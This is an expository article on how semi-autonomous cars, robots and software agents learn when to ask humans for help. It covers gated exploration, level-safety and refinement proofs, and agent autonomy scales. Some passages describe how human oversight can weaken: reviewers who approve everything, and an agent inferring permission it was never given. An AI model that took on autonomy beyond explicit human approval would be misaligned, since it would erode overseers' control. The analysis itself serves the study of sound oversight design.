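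Permission is relevant to deciding which level a particular car should use with a particular driver, because a driver who will take over anyway raises the cost of supervised driving. The objection is much more serious when people trust a machine too much. A supervisor who never looks up from a phone never overrides the car, so the cost of supervision appears to be only 1 unit however badly the car drives. Basich and colleagues assume that the person understands the system well enough to stop it from attempting what it cannot do. When that assumption is false, the person's responses give no warning, and only a separate test of the car's skill would reveal the problem.

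### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Designers of AI agents, programs that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks for a user, have proposed their own levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. Its example is an agent asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | How they divide the work |
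|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and share the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks the user for preferences and advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential step |
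| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

"Operator" here means the user who directs the agent, as opposed to an employee who assists machines from a distance.

According to Feng and colleagues, autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. They also separate autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends on what an agent can do. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without anyone checking it.

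Approval comes just above human control in the driving example, because the car asks before every manoeuvre at that level, but just below full autonomy in Feng and colleagues' scale, because the agent asks only about a few actions. Their scale also has no exact equivalent of supervised driving, since the observer can stop the agent but cannot take over and finish the job.

A four-step scale from the OECD fits the car more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes it as a scale on which the system makes recommendations for a human to act on, acts only with approval, acts unless a human stops it, or acts without human involvement. The paper also compares scales based on the AI's role or on how many tasks it can do without help. The labels are easy to confuse because the "consultant" is the AI on one scale but the user for Feng and colleagues.

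The five user roles are already in practical use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a survey of 30 widely used agents. The survey's website (AI Agent Index, 2025) places chat agents at levels 1 to 3, browser agents at levels 4 to 5, and business agents at levels 1 to 2 during design and 3 to 5 once in use. These levels reflect how developers describe their products, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents.

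A single autonomy level for a whole product hides differences between its tasks. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate its certificate. An autonomy profile is much more detailed because it sets the permitted levels separately for each action in each situation. An agent could then delete a temporary file unsupervised but need approval to delete a customer's records.

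An agent's level of autonomy is also an imperfect guide to its risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one click of approval to start making money may be about as risky as one that needs none.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is to run it on a set of tasks without help, then add more user involvement in each round until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. This relies on the kind of performance threshold that Basich and colleagues wanted to avoid. The result also depends on the agent's design as well as its skill, since it may fail the first round either because it cannot do the task or because its developers made it wait for approval that no one gives in that round.

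An agent with an assigned level still has to work out when to ask. At level 4, for example, it must recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues leave open how it could do so reliably.

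## How a system learns to work with less help

A system can learn when to ask for help by working with one person and recording how that person responds. A competence-aware system begins with a cautious autonomy profile and almost no information about the person. In driving simulations by Basich and colleagues, for instance, the car's initial estimate of the chance of an override was 50%.

### The learning loop

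The system repeats these steps:

1. It plans, looking for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that use only the levels in its autonomy profile.
2. It acts at the level the plan calls for.
3. It records the person's response, along with the situation, the action and the level.
4. It updates its feedback profile and its prediction of what the person does after taking control.
5. It plans again with the new estimates.
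6. Less often, it picks a level next to one it may already use and asks the person for permission to add it.

The last step is gated exploration. In machine learning, exploration means trying an option to learn about it, even if another option currently looks better. A car that has never overtaken unsupervised has no record of how well it does so, and it needs a way to learn this. Experimenting freely in traffic could kill someone, so the person decides whether the car tries it.

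Suppose the car has to pass parked trucks on clear days with little traffic. At first it may do this under human control, with approval or under supervision. With the costs from the navigation simulation, supervision costs 1 + 10p, where p is the chance of an override. A simple way to estimate p is to add one imaginary override and one imaginary attempt without an override to the real record:

estimate of p = (overrides + 1) / (attempts + 2)

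| Supervised attempts | Overrides | Estimate of p | Expected cost of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 14% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 9% | 1.9 |
| 40 | 2 | 7% | 1.7 |

As the estimate falls, the car eventually predicts that it could manage without the supervisor and save the remaining cost. It requests permission to pass trucks unsupervised in daylight, with clear visibility and sparse traffic. If the person agrees, the car adds that level to its profile for those conditions only and uses it in its next plan, but it still needs a supervisor in fog. If the person refuses, the profile doesn't change.

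Basich and colleagues estimated the responses with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, rather than with simple counts. As a result, a response at one junction also changed the estimates for similar junctions.

The car can move only one level at a time. If it starts with human control alone, it has to gain permission to act with approval, and then under supervision, before it can ask to drive unsupervised. It picks which level to ask about at random, favouring those with a low expected cost. In the simulations, levels became more likely to be picked if earlier draws had passed over them. With four levels, the researchers' formula always gives each one at least an 11% chance.

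A real person could not answer a separate question for every case. In the navigation simulation, a junction may or may not have pedestrians, the view may or may not be blocked, and there may be up to four other vehicles. Those 20 situations and five possible actions give 100 combinations at each junction, even before counting the direction of travel. A question about "clear days with little traffic" covers many of them at once, but a person who agrees to it also agrees to cases they may not have pictured.

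### What the person's permission guarantees

A system is level-safe if its autonomy profile contains only levels that the human authority would allow. Basich and colleagues prove that a system stays level-safe if it starts level-safe and changes its profile only through gated exploration.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the profile contains a level that the person would not allow. That level was not there at the start, so the system must have added it later. But the system adds a level only after the person agrees to it, and the person agrees only to levels they would allow, so the system could not have added this one. The proof does not use the system's estimates, so the result holds even if the car has badly misjudged both the road and the driver.

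However, level-safety concerns permission, and a system can have permission to do something dangerous. If unsupervised overtaking ends in a crash once in 500 attempts but the driver believes it never does, the driver may well agree to it. The car is then level-safe despite that crash rate.

The formal definition is weaker still, because it counts a level as allowed if the person would agree to it with any probability above zero. A person might think unsupervised driving at a certain junction is a bad idea but say yes by mistake 2% of the time. The definition of gated exploration doesn't stop the car from asking again after a refusal. If it asks 50 times, the chance of at least one mistaken yes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and the car would still count as level-safe.

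Designers of software agents face the same problem when reviewers approve everything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent's real autonomy is higher than its official level. It recommends collecting evidence that reviewers are really checking, such as how long they take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. Testers can also insert proposals with serious errors to see whether reviewers notice, while making sure those proposals can't take effect even if approved.

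Gated exploration also has no step that removes a level. The planner can return to supervision if frequent overrides make unsupervised driving a worse choice, but in the navigation simulation nobody overrides an unsupervised car. Once the car has permission to drive unsupervised, it gets no more evidence about whether that permission was wise, so a mistaken permission lasts until someone edits the profile.

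The guarantee also depends on the starting profile, which designers must choose before they know who will own the car. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or at large junctions, and looser ones on roads that tests suggest are low-risk. A very strict profile makes planning easier but may keep the car from reaching the best level of autonomy, while a very loose one gives the planner more to search and lets the car act at levels nobody wants.

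### Convergence to the best level

A system could be level-safe without ever acting alone, so Basich and colleagues also want it to become level-optimal, which means acting at its competence in every situation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that uses gated exploration becomes level-optimal as the number of human responses grows without bound.

The proof starts from the law of large numbers, which implies that the observed frequency of each response approaches its true probability. If the true probability that a person overrides an attempt is 10%, the estimate is typically off by about 3 percentage points after 100 attempts and 0.3 after 10,000. Eventually the estimates are good enough that another response would be very unlikely to change the choice of level. The system then stops exploring and uses the permitted level with the lowest expected cost. This is the best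 level if gated exploration has already added that level to the profile.

The theorem assumes that the chance of each response a person might give in a given case stays the same, even if some responses are mistakes. But real users change. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions in advance and interrupted more often. Basich and colleagues argue that people's responses should settle once they have seen enough of the system, provided its abilities stay fixed. They suggest a training period and agreed criteria for when to intervene. That is reasonable for a machine that rarely changes, but a software update can suddenly alter a system's abilities and make the old responses misleading.

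Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, measured what happens when the pattern is unstable. In a simulated drone-photography task, the human operator could be available, partly available or busy. The original system could not distinguish these states and reached 78% level-optimality. In a delivery task, it reached 100% when the weather and time of day stayed fixed, but as little as 70% when they varied. A version that could observe these conditions and the operators' states reached 100% in both tasks.

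The timing of human responses can also mislead the system. A driver may brake because of what the car seems about to do, while the system records an objection to what the car is doing now. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, proposes a way to learn from such anticipatory feedback.

Another assumption is that the system meets every case often enough to learn from it. Suppose a combination of conditions comes up once in 5,000 junctions and the car needs 20 responses to judge it. A car that crosses 20 junctions a day would take almost 14 years to collect them. Random forests can speed this up by using evidence from similar cases, but they may treat cases as similar that the person considers different.

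The system may also choose actions that don't produce the evidence it needs. With the costs above, the car starts by driving under supervision because that has an initial expected cost of 6, compared with 10 for human control. If human control cost only 5, the planner would hand every such manoeuvre to the person from the start. The car would then get no responses to its own driving, so it would never learn that the person was happy to let it drive. Gated exploration, as defined, does not solve this, because it adds levels to the profile without making the car use them. The theorem assumes that the car gets the responses.

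The best level must also be reachable through steps that the person permits. Someone might reasonably refuse to supervise a car because they know they cannot stay alert while watching a machine, yet be willing to drive, approve individual manoeuvres or let the car drive unsupervised. Since supervision lies between approval and unsupervised driving, the car could never reach unsupervised driving, the level that suits this person best.

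### Whether exploration can stop too early

The system cannot wait for infinitely many responses, so Basich and colleagues let it stop exploring once the expected value of another response falls below a small threshold, z, which they note happens after a finite time. In their proof, they then state that gated exploration has a nonzero probability of reaching the best level, and conclude that the system becomes level-optimal.

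This reasoning has a gap, because an event with a nonzero probability may not have happened by the time exploration stops. Suppose each exploration step has a 5% chance of adding the best level. If the system stops after 20 steps, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it has not added that level and will settle permanently on a worse one. If it never stopped exploring, this chance would shrink towards zero.

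A small z does not necessarily fix the problem, because the formula calculates the value of one response at a time. Suppose the car's present level has an average penalty of 4 units per manoeuvre, and the only penalty at an untried level is 10 units for each override. The car estimates a 30% chance that the person trusts it at that level and would override 20% of attempts, and a 70% chance that the person does not and would override 80%. The new level's average penalty would be 2 units in the first case and 8 in the second, so its expected penalty is 6.2 units.

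After one attempt without an override, the chance that the person trusts the car would rise to 63% and the expected loss would fall to 4.2. This is still more than 4, so no single response could change the car's choice, and the calculated value of another response is zero, which is below any threshold. After two attempts without an override, the expected loss would fall to 2.8 and the car would switch. If the person does trust the car, the car loses 2 units on every future manoeuvre by stopping early.

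This is a familiar danger in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a learner that tries each option once and from then on always picks the one that has done better so far. This learner has a one-in-four chance of getting stuck on the worse option. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reviews results by Rothschild and by Brezzi and Lai showing that even the best possible strategy can get stuck if it values future rewards less than present ones.

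Those results also suggest that stopping early is not always a mistake, since more exploration can take more effort than it is likely to save. But a system that stops at a fixed threshold lacks the guarantee the theorem appears to give it. Designers could restore most of the guarantee by making the system ask about every neighbouring level several times before it stops, or estimate the value of several responses together.

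### The two driving simulations

Basich and colleagues tested the loop in two simulations, where they simulated the human authority with software. Each simulated person had fixed rules, such as objecting to a left turn if the view was blocked and there was a pedestrian. A person's consistency was the share of the time they followed these rules. Otherwise, they responded at random.

The navigation simulation used a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts, with junctions, roads and occasional obstructions. The car could drive unsupervised on clear roads from the start, but at junctions and obstructions it first had to qualify to do so. The researchers compared it with a car that planned without considering the person and always drove under supervision.

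On one fixed route, with a person of consistency 0.9, the learning car's average cost over 100 simulated trips fell well below the other car's within 40 feedback signals. On random routes, the learning car became level-optimal in every situation it could reach, with all four simulated people. It also changed its routes to avoid downtown Amherst and the university campus, where crowds and blocked views made help more likely. These detours reduced overrides harmlessly, but penalising overrides can also create worse incentives.

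The person with a consistency of 0.8 had to give about twice as many signals as more consistent people. The threshold for unsupervised driving probably explains much of this. Under supervision a person has only two possible responses, so half of this person's random responses are overrides, and they override 10% of the manoeuvres they find acceptable. The car could drive unsupervised only once its estimate of the override rate fell below 15%, and it takes many observations to tell 10% from 15%. Someone with a consistency of 0.9 overrides only 5% of acceptable manoeuvres, which is easier to tell from 15%.

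By the same reasoning, a person who stayed at 0.6 would override 20% of acceptable manoeuvres, and a car with accurate estimates would never get past the threshold. The researchers did include a person who started at 0.6 but improved by 0.1 after each route and was perfectly consistent by the fifth. The car learned about as quickly from this person as from the steadier people. This is encouraging for users who soon understand their car, but it is little evidence about those who take months.

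The number of human signals grew linearly over 100 routes without the competence model, and the car needed far fewer with it. Part of this difference comes from counting only signals. The learning car ends up either unsupervised or under human control, and neither produces signals, even though driving takes more work than supervising. The fall in total cost is better evidence that the system saved effort, because the cost includes 10 units whenever the person drives.

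The other simulation covered a manoeuvre like the one around the parked truck, with a very high cost for a crash. The simulated person overrode the car if, for example, it went ahead without being able to see, or stopped when it was already fully in the oncoming lane. The car needed slightly more than 100 signals to become level-optimal in every situation it could reach, but it did not become level-optimal in every situation in the model, because some never came up. Its average cost, measured over 1,000 simulated attempts, fell as its choice of levels improved.

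Learning took longer here partly because the threshold was 5% instead of 15%. With the simple counting method above, the car would need 19 attempts in a row without an override to get below 5%, compared with five to get below 15%. Five is so few that a person who objects to one manoeuvre in four has a 24% chance of letting them all go by.

The simulations show that the loop can quickly learn a fixed set of rules from noisy responses, but they do not test gated exploration with people. The program added unsupervised driving automatically once the estimated override rate was low enough, so nobody had to understand a request, refuse it or regret agreeing to it.

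### Coding agents that adjust their own check-ins

Several designs from 2026 apply similar ideas to software agents. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that uses a developer's reactions to learn when to check in. They first surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 engineers, was that subtle bugs would get through review.

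Hedwig scores each proposed action between 0 and 1, using 13 features that include the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. If the score is above 0.9, Hedwig goes ahead silently. Between 0.2 and 0.9, it goes ahead but flags the action for later inspection, and below 0.2, it stops to ask the developer. It adjusts the weights of the features after each decision the developer makes. Hard rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, apply whatever the score.

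Gated exploration requires the developer to agree to each increase in autonomy, but this process does not. Hedwig may treat a developer's approval of five edits to a file as permission to make the sixth without asking, even though the developer never said so. As a safeguard, the developer can look up what Hedwig has learned and withdraw trust in one area, such as changes to a program's public interface, without erasing the rest.

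Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with a total of 11 write operations. They first trained it on 20 invented decisions, repeated three times, from either a cautious or a permissive developer. Another AI model judged which operations each developer would want to review. They compared Hedwig with Claude Code, which received the developer's preferences as written instructions.

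| Developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig was better for the cautious developer and worse for the permissive one. With 11 operations and one run per condition, the figures illustrate how Hedwig behaves but can't show which system is better in general. Hedwig also had an advantage, since Claude Code had no history to learn from. Nobody has yet reported a study of Hedwig with real users.

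One result casts doubt on what Hedwig learned. In a separate exercise with invented developers, training on the cautious developer's decisions shifted the weight for risky types of change towards automatic approval, while training on the permissive developer's decisions shifted it towards check-ins. These shifts look backwards, although changes in the other weights may have offset them.

### Promotion by evidence and permission

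*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a stricter design in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. The agent at first only observes, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces work that needs approval before it has any outside effect, and finally works alone under monitoring.

After the observation stage, each promotion requires evidence and a recorded decision by a person. The system divides an agent's work into windows of equal size and calculates the share of outputs in each window that needed correction. This share must be below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the organisation has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the outputs must also pass.

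Suppose each window has 50 outputs, and the reviewer corrects 10, 7, 4 and 2 of them in successive windows. The correction rate has fallen from 20% to 4%. If the limit is 5%, the agent qualifies and a person can promote it. But an agent that never needed a correction would not qualify, because its rate could not fall.

The system lowers the agent's level without waiting for a person if the correction rate gets too high or the work looks too different from what the agent has handled before. To regain the level, the agent has to meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation. Making demotion easier than promotion makes sense when an unnecessary demotion adds some reviewing time and an unnecessary promotion could do lasting harm. Gated exploration has no comparable way to lower the level.

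A fall from ten corrections to two could mean that the agent improved or that the reviewer stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and planting occasional test cases. The problem is likely to be worst at the top level, where people step in only for exceptions. The system receives few corrections there, so it needs the other signals to detect a decline.

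Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one AI model writing answers and another scoring their quality. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned a professional's materials into guidance on method and style. It dropped to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of producing answers. The pilot did not test promotion or demotion, so its results don't show whether the rules promote the right agents at the right time.

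*Soei* (2026) proposes a similar ladder for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended. An agent would have to meet set standards of evidence for each kind of task, and would drop a level automatically if its results got worse, for example after an upgrade to the underlying model. This would address the problem of software updates, as long as the tests cover what the update broke.

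### A robot that gets most of its help from software

The systems described so far learn when to use a person's help, but a system can also need less help because it becomes more skilled. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The arm learned by trial and error while a second program, the scheduler, decided who should control it.

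The scheduler could leave control with the policy the robot was learning or call on one of two automated helpers. One steered the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration. The other followed a programmed plan of movements, based on estimates of where the objects were. The scheduler learned which choice led to the best results, counting a small penalty for using either helper. A person could take over for safety, but the scheduler could not call on them.

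During training on a task that involved moving a ring, the learned policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%, and its success rate rose from zero to 88.33%. The two automated helpers had the other 64.22% of control at the start, so the robot mainly learned to work with less help from software.

Across the five tasks, people controlled the arm for an average of 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for an earlier method that relied on human corrections. On the ring task, people controlled it for about 24 seconds in 131 minutes of training. But the robot did not need less help overall, because people and software together controlled it for 56.04% of the steps. The figures for human control also exclude the time someone spent watching for unsafe behavior.

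If the helpers do all the work, there is no way to tell whether the learner has improved, a problem the scheduler shares with a car that always hands over control. Lin and colleagues therefore made the scheduler run the learned policy without help at regular intervals. The robot passed a trial if it made enough progress and stayed close to the demonstrated path. The trials got longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a safety failure. Nobody had to approve each trial, which is easier to justify for a robot arm folding a towel than for a car in the oncoming lane.

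The final policies succeeded in 89.67% of attempts on average, against 83.67% for the best earlier methods. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed on two tasks. Choosing among the three controllers at random with fixed probabilities lowered success from 88.33% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on the other. Removing the programmed plan lowered success to zero on both, because the robot then had almost no successes to learn from. The researchers did not test the system without its unassisted trials, so it is unknown how much those trials contributed.

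## When people react to things the system does not model

A system can learn how often a person objects in a given situation, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the system describes that situation. Suppose other cars are waiting behind the car that has stopped at the parked truck. The planner leaves them out of its model because they do not affect whether a manoeuvre will succeed or how safe it is, but the passenger can see them in the mirror. Basich and colleagues suggest that a passenger who would otherwise let the car wait for oncoming traffic may feel social pressure and take the wheel.

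Suppose the passenger always overrides the car when someone is waiting behind it and never does otherwise, and that someone is waiting half the time. The passenger is perfectly consistent, but the system records overrides in half of what it treats as identical situations. If supervising costs the person 1 unit, driving costs 5 and each override adds 10, the expected costs are:

| Level | Cars behind | No cars behind | Average |
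|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Human control | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A system that does not model the cars behind compares only the average penalties, so it hands over control every time, at a penalty of 5. If it did model them, it would hand over only when they were there, and its average penalty would be 3. Making the person drive when nobody is behind is improper reliance, because the penalty for having them watch would have been only 1. Improving the car's driving would not help, because it drives equally well in both cases. More responses would not help either, because they would only confirm the 50% estimate.

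If the penalty for having the person drive were 10 units, as in the simulations, the car would stay under supervision instead. It would still never qualify to pass the truck unsupervised, because an override rate of 50% is far above the limit.

A feature missing from the model can also determine what the machine is able to do. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them, and whose model does not distinguish the two kinds of door. A person who approves only push doors is right every time, but the answers appear arbitrary under the robot's model.

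### Overrides on a prototype car

Basich and colleagues also analysed how two safety drivers overrode a prototype self-driving car. The car either drove under their supervision or handed over control, and the drivers overrode it by braking or accelerating. For each driver, the researchers calculated how strongly three types of override correlated with 11 features in the car's model. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

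Two of the 66 correlations in the paper's table, −0.410 and −0.549, are stronger than the ±0.4 maximum stated in its text. Both are for the second driver. The discrepancy matters little, because even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in that type of override.

The researchers conclude that even experts struggle to list in advance everything that drivers react to. That may well be true, but weak correlations are not good evidence for it. In their navigation simulation, the person overrides a right turn only if something blocks the view and both a pedestrian and at least one other vehicle are present. If each condition independently holds half the time, each condition's correlation with overrides is only 0.38, even though the three together predict every override. The car's model might therefore have contained every feature the drivers used, with drivers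 reacting only to combinations of them.

The data better support the researchers' other conclusion, that one model of human responses will not fit everyone. One feature had a correlation of −0.146 with a type of override for the first driver and 0.255 for the second. The drivers were very similar in other respects, with correlations of 0.375 and 0.384 for another feature. Basich and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not give the number of overrides, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

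### How the system finds a missing feature

A car usually senses much more than its planner uses. Basich and colleagues call the features in the planning model active and the rest inactive. Their method, iterative state space refinement, uses the person's past responses to decide which inactive features to activate:

1. The system looks for situations in which it cannot predict any response to one of its actions with enough confidence.
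2. It picks one of these situations at random and divides its recorded responses into a training set and a validation set.
3. It ranks the inactive features by how well they might explain the responses. It can also consider sets of features, since some matter only in combination.
4. For each leading candidate, it trains a new feedback profile on the training set, with that candidate included.
5. It tests the new profiles on the validation set and picks the best.
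6. If the best profile beats the current one by a required margin, the system adds the candidate to its planning model and plans again.

The system repeats these steps as it collects more responses. The person does no extra work, because the method uses only responses the system would have recorded anyway.

The system must first distinguish a missing feature from an ordinary human mistake. In their 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues required at least 30 responses before the system could call a situation unpredictable. Later versions calculate how likely the responses would be if the situation had one correct answer and the person nearly always gave it. If the correct answer is to approve, and the person gives it 95% of the time, one refusal in three answers has a probability of about 14% and could easily be a mistake. Five refusals in ten would happen only about once in 16,000 times.

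To compare profiles in step 5, the researchers use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. Accuracy would be misleading because if a person overrides 5% of manoeuvres, a profile that never predicts an override is 95% accurate but useless. The coefficient for that profile is 0.

The system still does not revise its estimates of how well its actions work. It does not need to in the truck example, because the cars behind affect only the passenger. The robot also does not need to learn how badly it pulls doors, as long as the person never lets it try.

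### How many features to add

Two thresholds control how readily the system adds features. The first, δ, sets how predictable a situation has to be. If no response has a probability above 1 − δ, the system treats the situation as unpredictable. With δ at 0.1, for example, one response must have a probability above 90%. A smaller δ makes the system look for missing features in more situations, but δ should not be smaller than the person's error rate, because no feature can make someone 99% predictable if they answer wrongly 5% of the time.

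This setting is easy to confuse, as the campus delivery robot shows. The person helping the robot was 95% consistent, and both the 2020 paper and a 2021 follow-up, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, give δ as 0.95. Taken literally, this value would make a situation unpredictable only if each of the four possible responses had a probability of 5% or less, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 100%. Presumably, the required confidence was meant to be 95%.

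The second threshold, α, is the margin by which a new feature must improve the predictions. In the driving simulations, the Matthews coefficient had to rise by at least 0.2. In the 2021 campus simulation, a rise of 0.05 was enough if the new coefficient was above 0.5. A large margin keeps out useless features but may exclude one that matters only in rare situations. If a feature explains a fifty-fifty split in a situation that supplies 2% of the responses, it raises overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

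Adding every available feature would avoid this problem but create a larger one. In the navigation simulation, the inactive features were:

- whether there was a vehicle behind, to the left or to the right
- whether the car had been waiting
- whether it was day or night
- whether it was sunny, rainy or snowy

These have 96 possible combinations, so including them all would turn the 20 situations at each junction into 1,920. For a person who reacts only to the weather and the time of day, six combinations are enough, which gives 120 situations. Extra situations slow planning and leave fewer of the person's responses for each one, so the system needs more responses to learn anything.

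### Tests with simulated people

Basich and colleagues tested the method in both driving simulations, with people who followed the earlier rules and some additional ones. The "cautious" person took over in snow, or in rain at night. The "conscientious" person took over when the car held up someone behind it. The "rushed" person took over when the car waited too long or failed to go when it had priority. In the navigation simulation, the rules varied somewhat by manoeuvre, and only the "cautious" and "conscientious" people took part.

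In the simulation of passing an obstacle, the car with refinement reached level-optimality of 100% or close to it in the situations it visited, with fewer than 50 signals from each of the three people. The car without refinement learned to leave a large share of situations to full human control. Full human control was right in some weather or traffic conditions and wrong in others, but the car could not distinguish them. The mistake persisted because human control produces no signals.

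The navigation results were similar. With refinement, the car became level-optimal in every situation it visited and needed far fewer signals. For each simulated person, it added only features that person used, and it ignored the vehicles to its left and right, which neither person cared about.

In these tests, the car's list already included every feature that mattered. The obstacle-passing simulation also assumed that a person who took over would always get past the obstacle safely. Handing control to a rushed driver therefore counted as the right choice, although a real driver in a hurry might pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle. Refinement helps a system predict a person's reactions, but it does not show whether those reactions are sensible.

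The campus simulation tested whether the method could avoid misleading features. The person considered visibility at crosswalks, door size and how doors opened, but the robot's model at first left these out. In one building, door colour always matched door size, so colour would have predicted the answers there just as well. The robot still added the features that the person used. In the 2021 version, it also added the time of day as a stand-in for pedestrian traffic that it could not sense.

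After 200 deliveries in that version, the robot was level-optimal in nearly 100% of all situations and over 90% of those it had visited. A robot without refinement stayed at about 93% of all situations, and that figure was so high only because most places on the campus have no obstacle. In a 2020 experiment that repeated a single delivery, the robot without refinement was level-optimal in less than 40% of the situations it visited.

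A weakness of refinement is that a system can discover only features that vary in its experience. In that experiment, the robot used only one crosswalk, where visibility never changed, so it had no way to learn that visibility mattered to the person.

The researchers also tried the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a building with push and pull doors. The robot first took the shortest route and needed a person to open a pull door. After adding the type of door to its model, it avoided that door but tried another pull door, because it had not yet determined whether the problem was the door's type or that particular door. After another refusal, it took a longer route through push doors only.

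### Whether a new feature can make a situation less predictable

A simple example suggests that adding a feature can make a predictable situation unpredictable, although Basich and colleagues state in both 2021 and 2022 that this never happens and call their claim trivially true.

Suppose a robot asks a person for permission to use a crosswalk. 90% of requests come in clear weather, and the person always approves them. The other 10% come in fog, and the person approves half of them. Overall, the person approves 90% + 5% = 95% of requests, so the person's answer is predictable if the required confidence is 90%. Once the robot adds fog to its model, it has to predict the answers in clear weather and in fog separately.

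| Situation | Share of requests | Chance of approval | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk, before adding fog | 100% | 95% | Yes |
| Crosswalk in clear weather | 90% | 100% | Yes |
| Crosswalk in fog | 10% | 50% | No |

The person could still be perfectly consistent. For example, they might approve one-way streets in fog but refuse two-way streets. The robot would then need to model the type of street as well.

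Basich and colleagues argue that a new feature either leaves a situation unchanged or splits it, and that after a split the original situation "by definition no longer exists", so it has not become unpredictable. That is true of how the situations are defined, but the robot's confidence at the crosswalk in fog has still dropped from 95% to 50%. In their 2020 paper, they had instead required that a new feature not have this effect.

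Enforcing that condition here would be a mistake, because the robot would still predict a 95% chance of approval in fog. Under the 15% limit from the navigation simulation, a 5% objection rate would allow it to cross unsupervised in all weather, including fog, where the person objects half the time. A poor description of the situation can therefore cause under-reliance as well as improper reliance. Refinement may not catch this, because it looks for missing features only where responses are unpredictable. The robot would add fog to its model only if some other situation gave it a reason to.

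The researchers also prove that the system eventually reaches a point after which every situation is predictable, assuming that it can sense every feature the person uses, that the person is consistent and that every situation comes up often enough. The crosswalk example is consistent with this result. The number of unpredictable situations may rise along the way, but the splitting has to end because the list of features is finite.

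The required margin is a bigger problem for the proof, which assumes that some inactive feature will qualify whenever a situation is unpredictable. A feature that helps in only one rare situation may never improve the overall predictions by α, and that situation would then stay unpredictable. The system could avoid this by measuring the improvement separately in each situation.

### What refinement depends on

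If the system cannot sense what the person reacts to, it can at best use a substitute, as the campus robot did with the time of day. Basich and colleagues warned in 2020 that a substitute can mislead the system when it no longer tracks what the person reacts to. For example, the robot might expect a lunchtime crowd during the university holidays.

Refinement also does not help when the person misjudges the system. If someone wrongly believes that a robot can open pull doors and always approves them, their responses are perfectly predictable, so the method finds nothing to fix.

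The system must also identify its situation to record each response in the right place. Suppose a driver brakes when the car estimates a 60% chance that a pedestrian is behind a van. The car cannot determine whether to record the override under "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The meaning of competence is also unclear when the system has only probabilities for its situation. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the model to such cases.

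### Asking people what they noticed

People can often explain why they overrode a system, which the override alone does not show. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that lets people correct a robot in ordinary language. If someone tells a robot arm not to spill coffee on a laptop, a language model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature and then widen it to cover all electronic devices. It can also remove features that do not matter, such as the distance to a bowl, whereas iterative state space refinement only adds features.

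In seven simple simulated tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated robot arm and rated FLEX above two other methods at understanding what they meant. However, the experimenters chose the preferences that participants had to convey. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

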